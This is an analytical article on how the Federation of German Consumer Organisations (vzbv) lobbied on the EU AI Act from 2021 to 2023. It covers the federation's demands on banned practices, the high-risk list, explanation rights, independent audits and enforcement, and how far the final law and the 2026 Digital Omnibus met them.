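# The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and the negotiation of the EU AI Act, 2021–2023

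## Who is vzbv, and what was being negotiated?

The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), in English the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, is the umbrella organisation of Germany's consumer associations. From 2021 to 2023 it lobbied over the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU's lawmakers reached a political deal on it in December 2023. vzbv never opposed having such a law, but it thought the Commission's draft did too little for consumers. It asked for enforceable rights, independent checks on AI systems and, towards the end, binding duties for developers of large AI models.

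### The federation

Three consumer bodies, the oldest dating from 1953, merged in 2000 to form vzbv. Its core members are the sixteen Verbraucherzentralen (consumer centres), one for each federal state, which advise people individually. Another 27 organisations belonged to it in January 2021, according to vzbv's *The Voice of Consumers* (2021). They include the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund and Stiftung Warentest, a foundation that tests products. The members elect a council of eight, four of them from the consumer centres, and the council appoints and supervises the executive director. In its profile, vzbv (2023) counted 166 employees in its permanent organisation and 64 more on projects.

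The federal government finances much of vzbv's work. vzbv receives a standing grant from the ministry responsible for consumer protection, which was the Justice Ministry in 2021 and the Environment Ministry by 2023. Federal authorities also supply most of its project funds. It also receives membership fees, reimbursements and recovered legal costs. vzbv was therefore partly lobbying a government that funded it, and by late 2023 it disagreed with that government over foundation models. Under German law, an association may bring a representative action, a lawsuit on behalf of many consumers, only if companies supply no more than 5% of its funds, according to the Bundestag's research service (2025).

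Suing companies is a large part of vzbv's work. It is on the official list of bodies entitled to go to court over breaches of consumer law, as the OLG Koblenz (2025), a higher regional court, set out in a judgment on one of its cases. vzbv usually begins with a letter telling the company to stop, and seeks an injunction if the company refuses. It opens 200 to 300 such actions a year, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband*, a profile by BEUC, the European federation to which it belongs. More than half of its legal actions end out of court with a signed promise to stop, according to *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021), vzbv's main paper on the draft AI Act.

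Winning money for consumers was harder. The model declaratory action, which Germany introduced in 2018, let vzbv ask a court to establish for many people at once whether a company was liable, but it did not make the company pay them. vzbv's proceedings against Volkswagen nevertheless ended in a settlement worth €830 million. Germany created an action for payment only on 13 October 2023 (PwC Deutschland, *Abhilfeklagen in der ganzen EU*, 2023), two months before the deal on the AI Act. An organisation with this history reads a draft law partly as a future litigant, which helps to explain why vzbv wanted the Act on the EU's list of laws that permit representative actions.

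vzbv has had an office in Brussels since 2012. It works there largely through BEUC (Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs), the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations, of which it is a founding member. It uses German experience to help shape BEUC's positions and then defends what was agreed, so that consumer groups make the same case to EU lawmakers. This makes it hard to tell which organisation first proposed a given demand. BEUC's *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021) appeared two months after vzbv's main paper, and the two overlap heavily.

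Klaus Müller, who had headed vzbv since 2014 and sat on BEUC's board, spoke for vzbv when the draft came out. He left to become president of the Federal Network Agency on 1 March 2022 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022). Jutta Gurkmann stood in until 4 July 2022, when Ramona Pop, a Green politician and former economy senator in Berlin's state government, took over. The change of leadership had little visible effect on vzbv's work on AI; the same team, Digital and Media, issued the main papers before and after it.

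### How the draft sorted AI systems

The duties in the Commission's draft depended more on how an AI system was used than on the technology inside it. Article 5 banned four practices: manipulating people subliminally, exploiting the weaknesses of children or of old or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities (grading people's trustworthiness by their behaviour) and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by authorities in public places.

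The draft allowed high-risk systems subject to strict duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These systems were either AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex II), or AI for listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III). Article 52 required little more than disclosure for three other kinds of system. People had to be told when they were dealing with a machine, when a system was reading their emotions, or when a video or recording was a deepfake. The draft imposed no duties on any other systems.

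BEUC pointed out that the draft defined AI very broadly and barred member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act itself allowed it, yet applied nearly all its requirements only to a short list of high-risk systems. A system outside that list would therefore have escaped nearly all the European rules and, on BEUC's reading, any stricter German ones as well. This made the EU negotiations considerably more important for vzbv, which could not count on German law to provide protections the Act left out.

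Suppose a software company sells a bank a program that rates loan applicants. The company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system professionally, and the loan applicant is neither. (The 2021 draft called the bank the "user"; Parliament's 2023 text said "deployer", and the final Act kept that word.) Rating creditworthiness is on the Annex III list, so before the sale the program has to pass a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under the draft, the software company would in most cases have done this check itself. Only systems for remote biometric identification called for a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to do such checks, while products under Annex II followed the procedures of their own safety laws.

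### From White Paper to trilogue

EU laws of this kind start with a Commission proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, each work out their own version. Representatives of the three institutions then settle the final text in closed negotiations called the trilogue. Lobbyists do not take part in the trilogue and can only try to persuade the negotiators.

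vzbv started before there was a draft. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that floats ideas ahead of a proposal. It suggested legal requirements only for AI applications that posed a high risk and also belonged to a listed sector such as healthcare or transport. In its reply, vzbv's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 11 May, the federation objected that a dangerous application in an unlisted sector, such as insurance, would escape altogether. It also disliked the all-or-nothing result and asked for several levels of risk, with duties to match.

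The draft of 21 April 2021 dropped the double test and had more than two levels, which gave vzbv some reason to be pleased with its structure. But in vzbv's first reaction that month, Müller called the approach "too weak and not ambitious enough" because it concentrated on a limited set of high-risk systems and neglected the rest, including medium-risk ones. The full position paper followed on 5 August 2021, and a shorter German version came out later.

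The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Its most general change was to the definition of AI. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reported that the governments had narrowed it to systems developed through machine learning and through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council also added rules for general-purpose AI, which can be used for many tasks and to which vzbv had devoted no section in 2021. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, adding new rights for individuals and duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models that others adapt to their own purposes. vzbv published its *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023) on 7 July, when the trilogue was already under way. The negotiators reached a deal that December.

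Article numbers differ between versions of the AI Act, so a reference to one needs to name the version. Parliament numbered the articles it inserted by adding letters to existing numbers, and the final Act renumbered the whole text. The right to an explanation, for example, was Article 68c in Parliament's text and is Article 86 in the law, while the labelling duties moved from Article 52 to Article 50. vzbv's 2023 paper gives two numbers for Parliament's fundamental rights impact assessment, which deployers would have to carry out before using a high-risk system. The summary incorrectly lists it as Article 68b, and the main text correctly lists it as Article 29a.

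### Citizens, patients, employees

The many amendments that vzbv proposed in 2021 rested on one general complaint, that the draft dealt with risks to people as citizens, patients, employees and students, but hardly with risks to them as consumers. In Annex III, vzbv found only one "classic" consumer application that private companies typically provide, namely credit scoring. It said that most AI systems in the other areas already fell under European legislation, so it doubted that consumers would gain much from the Act even there.

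Much of this depended on what counts as harm. The Commission had in mind injury, damage to health and violations of fundamental rights. vzbv wanted financial loss and breaches of consumer rights to count too. It had already explained why in its 2020 comments. If an algorithm charges single parents slightly higher prices, vzbv wrote, each of them may lose little while the group as a whole loses a great deal. Anti-discrimination law may not help, since it does not cover every characteristic by which a seller can sort people. A law that covers only serious harm to individuals will tend to miss such losses.

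vzbv argued that there were two gaps in the protection consumers already had under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law on which the White Paper had relied. First, the GDPR regulates certain automated decisions, but not profiling or scoring as such, nor software that prepares a decision for a human to take. Second, it covers only personal data, while companies increasingly feed their systems other data as well. The first gap seems more important, because a clerk who formally makes the decision can in practice simply follow the score.

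The draft also left consumers out of its definition of "user", which covered only businesses, authorities and others who used AI professionally. A person using a health app on their phone, for example, was not a "user". *KI-Regeln für Fairness und Verbrauchervertrauen*, vzbv's German summary, warned readers of this in a footnote. vzbv saw the omission as a symptom of the lack of consumer focus throughout the draft and asked for a definition of non-professional users. BEUC made the same point in October, and noted that the Act's stated objectives did not include consumer protection, although Article 38 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a high level of it.

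The complaint was right about the gap, but the proposed remedy was a little muddled. The draft used "user" mainly for someone with obligations, and nobody wanted to give a phone owner the same duties as a bank. vzbv's new definition was also meant to cover two different groups: people who run an AI program privately, and people about whom somebody else's program makes a decision. A loan applicant belongs to the second group and does not use anything. Such people lacked rights against the provider and the bank, and most of vzbv's concrete proposals were about those rights. The draft did protect consumers through product safety, for example when they buy a medical device with AI in it. But it mostly left out consumers as parties to a contract, who can be overcharged, misled or turned away.

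### Two papers of different kinds

In August 2021 the Commission's draft was the only text, and vzbv proposed changes to it in a 28-page paper. Many of these were entirely new provisions, such as a duty to explain individual results to consumers on request. By July 2023 Parliament and the Council had their own versions. In a trilogue paper about half as long, vzbv went through the three texts point by point and said whose version the negotiators should take, often citing the number of the parliamentary amendment. It mostly sided with Parliament, but it preferred the Council's wording on life and health insurance and the Commission's original rule for deciding which systems count as high-risk. The changes vzbv itself proposed were now limited to details, such as deleting a word that would weaken a ban.

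vzbv's positions on the definition of AI illustrate its change of role. In 2020 it proposed the concept of "algorithm-based decision-making" because it feared that companwould evade the rules by arguing that their products were not really AI. In 2021 it defended the Commission's definition as "appropriate, and not too broad". In 2023, after the Council had narrowed that definition, vzbv backed Parliament's, which followed the OECD's. It kept the same aim throughout but changed its argument. In 2023 it objected to any definition that referred to specific techniques, whereas two years earlier it had welcomed an annex listing them.

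Agreement between vzbv and Parliament in 2023 is by itself weak evidence of influence. BEUC had asked for many of the same things, and vzbv had followed the EU's data protection authorities on biometric surveillance and emotion recognition. The 2023 paper also leaves out some of what vzbv still wanted. In 2021, vzbv had called for consumer groups and other civil society organisations to have the right to request audits of high-risk systems. It did not repeat the demand in 2023, most likely because none of the three texts contained a clause it could endorse.

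## Which AI uses did vzbv want banned or strictly regulated, and what were consumers to be told?

The Commission's draft placed few restrictions on companies that overcharge, mislead or turn away their customers. To change this, vzbv wanted longer lists of banned practices (Article 5) and high-risk uses (Annex III). It also wanted companies to explain their AI systems' decisions to the people affected.

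### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the draft banned AI systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. An authority would have had to prove the hidden technique, the aim behind it, the effect on behaviour and the harm. In 2021 vzbv concluded that the ban would probably be unenforceable.

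vzbv objected mainly to the phrase "in order to", which made the ban on manipulative AI depend on intent. A provider is unlikely to admit that it intended harm. vzbv gave the example of stalking software marketed as a tool for keeping track of children. The example shows how easily a seller can claim an innocent purpose, but the ban would probably not have covered such software anyway, because it spies on people rather than manipulating them.

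The clause also left out financial loss, which is what manipulated consumers usually suffer. vzbv pointed to video games, whose makers can use AI to work out which offer will keep a particular player spending. Gamers in Germany spent almost €1.8 billion on in-game purchases in 2018, and in one survey 20% of buyers had not realised that what they bought would give them no advantage. vzbv had no estimate of how much of the €1.8 billion was due to manipulation. But games illustrate a point that vzbv took from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, that harm can build up without any single event being serious.

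vzbv read the clause as an attempt to ban dark patterns, designs that unfairly steer users' choices. One of its examples was Amazon, which, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council, seemed to obstruct customers deliberately when they tried to cancel a Prime subscription. Yet a confusing cancellation page is not subliminal, since the customer can see all of it. vzbv spelled out this problem only in 2023. The word "subliminal", vzbv then argued, confined the ban to techniques that people can barely notice and left them unprotected against manipulation that they can just notice.

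vzbv's own wording of 2021 went too far the other way. It would have banned AI systems from using dark patterns "by presenting end user choices in a non-neutral manner", which a web shop arguably does whenever it lists its most profitable product first. By 2023 vzbv had dropped this formula and was editing Parliament's text, which added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the subliminal ones. Parliament and the Council had both weakened the requirement of intent by extending the ban to systems that merely had the effect of distorting behaviour. vzbv wanted to delete "purposefully" because it brought the requirement back. It also objected to the condition that people must have taken a decision they would not have taken otherwise, which it thought impossible to prove.

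The final clause protects consumers better than the draft did, but it contains nearly all the words vzbv objected to in 2023. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency Müller left vzbv to run, lists the conditions, all of which must be met. The techniques must still be "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive", but distorting behaviour can be either their objective or their effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, which is hard to reconcile with "purposefully". The harm may now be financial, as a recital confirms, but it must be "significant". The ban may therefore still not cover small losses spread over many players, unless a court adds them up for the whole group. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) identified three subliminal and five manipulative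 techniques that AI could use, and proposed rewording Article 5 to protect people better.

The condition about what people would otherwise have decided also remained, but it may be less of an obstacle than vzbv thought. Nobody can show what a single customer would have done, but online companies routinely measure how customers respond to different designs. vzbv had cited the Canadian car insurer Kanetix, which used AI to target undecided customers and raised its conversion rate by 13%. An authority that obtained such figures could show an effect on customers as a group.

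### Vulnerability, social scoring and biometrics

The draft also banned AI systems from exploiting the weaknesses of children and of old or disabled people. vzbv replied that grief, exhaustion, pain or medication can make anyone temporarily vulnerable, and wanted the ban to protect all consumers at such times. It argued that AI differs from human salespeople who exploit weaknesses, because a salesperson cannot draw on detailed data about each customer and millions of others in real time, or do this to many people at once. That is a good reason to treat AI differently, but most of vzbv's examples were of ordinary personalisation, such as individual discounts and page layouts, and did not show companies singling out vulnerable people.

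In 2023 vzbv settled for the proposed additions of personality traits and a person's social or economic situation. The final Act protects people because of their age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". This may help someone deep in debt, but probably not someone recently bereaved.

vzbv wanted the ban on social scoring extended to companies. The draft banned it only for public authorities, although companies can also shut people out by grading their trustworthiness. vzbv cited an Airbnb patent for using social media and other online data to predict whether a guest could be trusted. It accepted the draft's conditions, which made scoring illegal if it led to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Credit scoring would therefore have remained legal, under strict rules. The Council and Parliament both extended the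 ban to companies, and so does the final Act.

vzbv failed to get the same extension for remote biometric identification. In 2021 it wanted to stop companies from identifying people in public places, whether live or from recordings, and mentioned smart glasses, phone apps and cameras in shopping centres. It acknowledged that the GDPR already applied, but thought the risk to fundamental rights serious enough for an outright ban. In 2023 vzbv backed Parliament's ban on live identification, which included companies, and accepted that the police could search recordings in serious cases with prior judicial authorisation. The final ban covers only live identification for law enforcement, as the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sets out. Parliament did win a ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or surveillance cameras,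 which vzbv had also supported.

vzbv retreated furthest on emotion recognition. In 2021 it wanted to ban companies from analysing consumers' emotions except for clearly beneficial purposes, such as medical care. It feared that a car dealer, for example, could use such software to manipulate a customer during a sale. It also cited the insurer Lemonade, which had analysed customers' faces in videos of their claims for signs of fraud. Its proposed exceptions fitted badly with this example, because they included fraud detection.

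By July 2023 vzbv was asking only that emotion recognition be classed as high-risk, as Parliament had proposed. None of the three texts contained a general ban on its use by companies, so vzbv probably thought it could not get one. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and classes other uses of it as high-risk (listed in Statewatch's *Annex I*). A shop may therefore still use emotion recognition on its customers' faces if data protection law allows it, but it must tell them.

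### The high-risk list

vzbv wanted to add uses to Annex III, the high-risk list, out of the same concern about financial loss. For some systems that could cost consumers money, however, it preferred a medium-risk category with more duties than the labelling that the draft required.

| AI use | vzbv in 2021 | vzbv in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Already in the draft | High-risk, with no exception for fraud detection | High-risk, except systems for detecting financial fraud |
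| Insurance | High-risk for all types, including claims handling | High-risk for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Same as vzbv in 2023 |
| Automated investment | High-risk | No demand | Not on the list |
| Payment and debt collection | High-risk | No demand | Not on the list |
| Other scoring that decides access to services or markets | High-risk | No demand | No general entry |
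| Access to the housing market | High-risk | No demand | Not on the list |
| Emotion recognition by companies | Ban with exceptions | High-risk | High-risk; ban at work and in education |
| Recommender systems of very large platforms | No demand | High-risk | Not on the list |

Insurance was vzbv's "most obvious example" of a use missing from the list. Car insurers had begun to set premiums by how people drove, and Generali's Vitality programme did something similar for life insurance. vzbv feared that insurers would use such schemes to price some groups out of the market and so undermine the sharing of risk between healthy and sick people. In 2023 Parliament proposed to cover AI that influenced who was eligible for life or health insurance, while the Council's version covered risk assessment and pricing. vzbv chose the Council's version because an insurer can exclude people through the price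 without formally rejecting them. The Council's wording is now law, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. The list does not include AI for car, liability or household insurance, or for handling claims.

vzbv lost on fraud detection. Parliament wanted to exempt fraud-detection systems from the entry on credit scoring. vzbv objected that some such systems had been error-prone and discriminatory, and cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had caused "harm and despair to thousands of persons". The scandal was a weak argument against this particular exemption, since it concerned public benefits, which Annex III covers separately. The exemption may also turn out to be small. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) keep a credit-scoring system in the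 high-risk class even if it can also help to detect fraud. Only a separate system with its own purpose would escape.

Recommender systems choose what users of a social network see. vzbv supported Parliament's proposal to classify those of very large platforms as high-risk because they tend to spread false information, hate speech and conspiracy theories. This concern was about people as citizens, and vzbv had thought the Commission's draft already favoured citizens over consumers. The final Act left the proposal out, and these systems are still regulated mainly by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

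vzbv also tried to make it easier to extend the list later. Under the draft, the Commission could add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. vzbv wanted to open the list to new areas and to economic harm. The final Act kept both restrictions, so the Commission cannot simply add debt collection if complaints about it mount.

### A rejected transfer

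vzbv included debt collection on its list because complaints about online payment services had increased during the pandemic. A large provider was rejecting customers' transfers, apparently because the stated purpose did not exactly match its specifications, as might happen if a customer left a digit out of an invoice number. The provider then used a debt collection agency and charged the customer for the extra cost. vzbv thought this was obviously unjustified because the provider had told customers it was rejecting their transfers, so it must have known whose money it was.

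The 2021 draft would not have helped these customers. Annex III covered software that judged whether people were creditworthy, but these customers had already tried to pay. The labelling duties for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes would not have applied either.

vzbv's version would have classed the payment software as high-risk and required an independent body to check it before it came onto the market. A customer could also have demanded an explanation, learned that the transfer had failed because of the invoice number, and used this to dispute the charge. Whether the customer owed the money would still have depended on contract law.

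The final Act gives the customer no more protection than the draft did, since Annex III does not cover payment or debt collection. The software may not count as AI under the Act. The final definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. vzbv only presumed that the process was fully automated, and a program can compare two pieces of text by a fixed rule. The case is therefore a good example of economic harm, but it is doubtful as an example of harm from AI. The customer can still turn to ordinary consumer law, or to the GDPR if the decision was fully automated and its effects were serious enough.

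### What consumers were to be told

In 2021 vzbv wanted consumers to be able to demand an explanation of the result in their own case. The GDPR, in its view, required companies to explain only in general terms how a system worked. A rejected loan applicant, for example, would have received four things under vzbv's proposal:

- the data behind the decision, in plain language and machine-readable form, with its sources and who first collected it
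- the model's underlying logic and the criteria that it optimises
- measures of the system's fairness, robustness and accuracy
- the purpose for which the company used it

With this information the applicant might discover, for instance, that the bank had relied on somebody else's unpaid bill.

The 2021 paper contained no separate duty to tell consumers that an AI system was involved, though without knowing this they could make little use of a right to ask about it. In 2023 vzbv supported Parliament's proposal that deployers inform consumers whenever they use a high-risk system on them. It also accepted a shorter explanation, covering the role of the system, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. The deployer would give this explanation, whereas the detailed 2021 proposal had put the duty on the provider. The change made sense because a deployer, such as a bank that has refused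 a loan, knows the reasons for its decision, which the software company usually does not.

Both rights are in the final Act. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. This includes decisions that a clerk formally takes with the system's help. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers all of Annex III except critical infrastructure, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers.

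The negotiators narrowed Parliament's version of the right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act omits the input data, where an applicant would look for errors. Parliament would also have let people demand an explanation when a decision harmed their "socio-economic well-being", but under the final Act they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A customer who pays too much for life insurance therefore has to present the loss as, for example, discrimination.

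vzbv expected companies to object to the cost and to the loss of trade secrets. Providers, vzbv replied, had to produce much of the information for the conformity assessment anyway, so passing it on would cost little. This is convincing for general figures such as error rates but less so for individual cases, where someone has to trace one person's data and explain one result. On trade secrets vzbv said only that it was not asking companies to disclose them. That does not settle the matter, because the criteria that a model optimises may be exactly what a company wants to keep secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice found a workable answer for the GDPR: a company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

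vzbv also wanted providers to publish general information about each high-risk system, including the kinds of data it used, its logic and its fairness, because it considered the planned EU database too superficial. It slightly undersold the draft here. Most providers would have had to file their instructions for use in that public database, and these describe a system's capabilities and limits.

### Overlap with other laws, and the burden on firms

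vzbv remarked that European law already covered most AI systems in areas such as employment and medicine. A critic could make the same argument against vzbv's additions to the list, since insurance, banking and consumer contracts are also heavily regulated. For example, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not the seller uses AI, and generally doesn't require proof of intent.

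vzbv's reply was mainly about data protection, where it pointed to the gaps in the GDPR on scoring and on data that is not personal. The Court of Justice partly closed the gap on scoring on 7 December 2023, in the week of the political deal. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. vzbv's two papers say much less about the overlap with consumer and insurance law. The best argument for its position is probably that those laws mostly judge a company's conduct afterwards, whereas high-risk status requires tests and documentation before anyone uses the system.

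The other objection is the burden on firms. vzbv addressed it only for the fundamental rights impact assessment, whose cost it called relatively low compared with the harm that high-risk systems can do, though it gave no figures. The EU's lawmakers have since conceded part of the objection in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected", which they attribute to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and they therefore postponed the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that this was not enough, because the Act overregulates high-risk systems and the Omnibus only delayed the duties.

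The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left the substance of Annex III unchanged, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The existing bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026.

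The Omnibus delays the duty to tell people about high-risk systems. It does not formally delay the right to an explanation under Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not apply until December 2027, so a rejected loan applicant probably cannot rely on it before then.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer. Under Article 111(2), reproduced as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. If one copy was sold before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A bank could buy a credit-scoring program in 2028 and not have to give its customers notice or an explanation under the Act, as long as the program was first sold before December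 2027 and has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems that only companies use have no such deadline.

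## Who was to check AI systems and enforce the rules?

The duties for high-risk systems do little to protect a loan applicant unless somebody checks that the software meets them. The Commission's draft left most of this checking to the providers. vzbv wanted outsiders to do it, and consumers and their organisations to be able to go to an authority or a court when something went wrong.

### Providers checking themselves

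Under the 2021 draft, a software company assessing its own credit-scoring program would have compared its quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, signed a declaration and attached the CE mark, by which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU rules. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were to give the company specific criteria for the assessment.

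The exception for remote biometric identification was narrower than vzbv described, because a provider that had fully applied harmonised standards could choose the internal check instead of a notified body. The Commission explained in a recital that professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, so it seemed sensible to limit outside assessment of other AI systems, at least at first.

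In 2021 vzbv objected that standards cannot capture the social effects of choices about data. For example, if a provider "cleans" its training data by deleting everyone with gaps in their address history, it may remove most recent immigrants, and the program will then assess them using data about other people. vzbv thought that finding such hidden discrimination takes people trained in the social sciences as well as in data analysis, and that a company checking its own compliance with a standard would miss it.

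This is a good argument against relying on standards, but a weaker one for requiring notified bodies. vzbv wanted these bodies to base their assessments on established standards too, so they may miss the same problems as a provider assessing its own system, although they have less reason to ignore them.

vzbv also argued that companies misuse self-declared marks. It cited manufacturers that had put the CE mark on products that broke the rules, some of them dangerous, and a British trading standards office's warning that cheap chargers for phones and toys could kill. But a seller who puts a false CE mark on a charger might well forge a test certificate too. These cases support more inspections of goods already on sale at least as much as they support independent assessment beforehand.

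vzbv relied on a 2020 survey by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, to show that self-checks do not earn consumers' trust. In the survey, 85% of German consumers said that AI systems should come onto the market only after independent auditors had assessed their safety, and 17% said that self-assessment by the provider was enough. vzbv gave neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. The two figures add up to 102%, so they probably come from separate questions, and a few people may have agreed with both statements. The TÜV-Verband had an interest in the result, because its members sell inspections and were obvious candidates to become notified bodies.

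The survey is decent evidence that people like the idea of independent testing, but it does not show that such testing would find the discrimination that worried vzbv. In a BEUC survey that vzbv also cited, about 56% of respondents had little trust in the authorities to control AI effectively.

### Independent audits

vzbv's alternative would have worked as follows:

1. Before a high-risk system first came onto the market, a notified body would assess it under Annex VII of the draft, which covered the provider's quality management and technical documentation.
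2. The system would need another independent assessment if there were well-founded indications that it no longer met the requirements, for instance because the provider had changed it or a customer was using it in a new context.
3. Consumer, human rights, labour and environmental organisations with the necessary expertise could request an audit by a notified body. They would need reasonable indications that the system broke European or national law, significantly harmed people's wellbeing or security, or posed significant environmental risks.
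4. The provider would have to give the auditors all the data, documentation and records they needed.
5. The notified body would publish its findings. Confidentiality agreements could protect sensitive information, but the provider could not invoke trade secrets to keep information from the auditors or out of the report.

The audits on request, the more original idea, could have looked beyond compliance with the AI Act, which is all a conformity assessment checks, to whether a system broke consumer or anti-discrimination law and how it affected particular social groups. The draft already let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, demand a provider's documentation. vzbv argued that civil society organisations should have a role as well because they know the risks in their own fields. The consumer centres, for example, may hear from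 dozens of rejected borrowers before any authority notices a pattern.

vzbv left some practical questions open. It did not say who would pay for an audit, who would decide whether the indications were reasonable, or what an authority had to do after a damning report. Nor did it rule out that the notified body that had approved a system would later audit it, and so judge its own work.

vzbv also feared that trade policy could make audits impossible. A study it had published found that the World Trade Organization was discussing rules against the forced disclosure of source code, which might prevent the EU from requiring transparency and independent assessments. It asked the EU to agree only to trade rules that left room for the AI Act.

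In the introduction to its July 2023 paper, vzbv still called for more independent assessment, but its core recommendations no longer included notified-body checks for all high-risk systems or audits at the request of civil society. The recommendations mentioned independent experts only in connection with foundation models.

The final Act kept self-assessment. Under Article 43, providers check their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including credit scoring and insurance. Providers of biometric systems need outside assessment by a notified body only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards, or if no such standards exist. Germany's implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), therefore provides for notified bodies only for biometric systems and for AI connected with regulated products. After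 a substantial change to a credit-scoring program, the provider must carry out a new assessment itself. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

### Who decides that a system is high-risk?

By 2023 vzbv was more worried about another form of self-assessment. Under the Commission's original Article 6, every system intended for a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to let providers exempt a system if they considered it posed no significant risk.

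vzbv recommended going back to the Commission's version. The listed uses were already narrow, it argued, and their potential for harm was evident. Providers had "an overwhelming incentive to over-emphasise benefits and downplay risks", and the Act would become "a toothless tiger". vzbv added that vague exemptions lead to lawsuits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The Council's wording would also have reopened a gap that vzbv had criticised in the GDPR, since a bank could call a score accessory whenever a clerk formally took the decision.

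vzbv left out a safeguard in Parliament's version. The provider would have had to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. This made the exemption less of a free choice than vzbv suggested, although an overworked authority might simply have let the three months pass.

The case for an exemption is that the Commission's rule would have covered harmless tools. For example, the list includes software that filters job applications, and a program that only finds duplicate applications could fall under it. Its developer would then have had to meet the same requirements as the developer of a program that ranks candidates. The burden would have been heaviest for small companies, which weakens vzbv's claim that the original rule was better for them. The objection matters less for consumers. A program that corrects the grammar in a bank's letters does not evaluate anyone's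 creditworthiness, so it would not have been on the list.

Article 6(3) of the final Act contains an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. It can apply when a system only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed,
- detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it, or
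- does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption for preparatory work, which might otherwise have covered many scoring programs, probably harms consumers less than vzbv feared. Under the Act, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and rating a loan applicant or calculating someone's life insurance premium will almost always involve profiling.

The procedure in the Act as adopted in 2024 is looser than Parliament's, however. A provider claiming the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, but does not have to wait for an authority's answer. An authority can correct a wrong classification afterwards, but it can fine the provider for the misclassification itself only if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, which again requires proving intent.

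### Complaints and impact assessments

The Commission's draft gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain to an authority. Parliament added that right, along with a right to take an authority to court. vzbv supported both. It expected complaints to push companies to comply, especially with the bans in Article 5, and cited the weak enforcement of the GDPR as a warning of what happens when authorities neglect their duties.

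Only the right to complain survived. Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises AI systems on the market. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. If the authority does not act, the complainant has to rely on national administrative law and may struggle to show that the authority had any obligation to them. In *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025), vzbv counted only two individual rights for consumers in the Act, the right to complain and the right to an explanation.

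Organisations can also complain, so vzbv can gather cases from the consumer centres and present them to the authority. This is the closest the Act comes to the audits vzbv wanted in 2021, but the authority decides whether to investigate, and nobody has to publish a report.

vzbv also wanted authorities to have an explicit mandate to investigate AI systems that might violate consumer rights. Parliament's version of Article 65 provided for this by counting harm to consumer protection as a risk. The corresponding Article 79 of the final Act refers only to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An authority that receives a complaint about an overpriced contract may therefore find it has no grounds to use that procedure.

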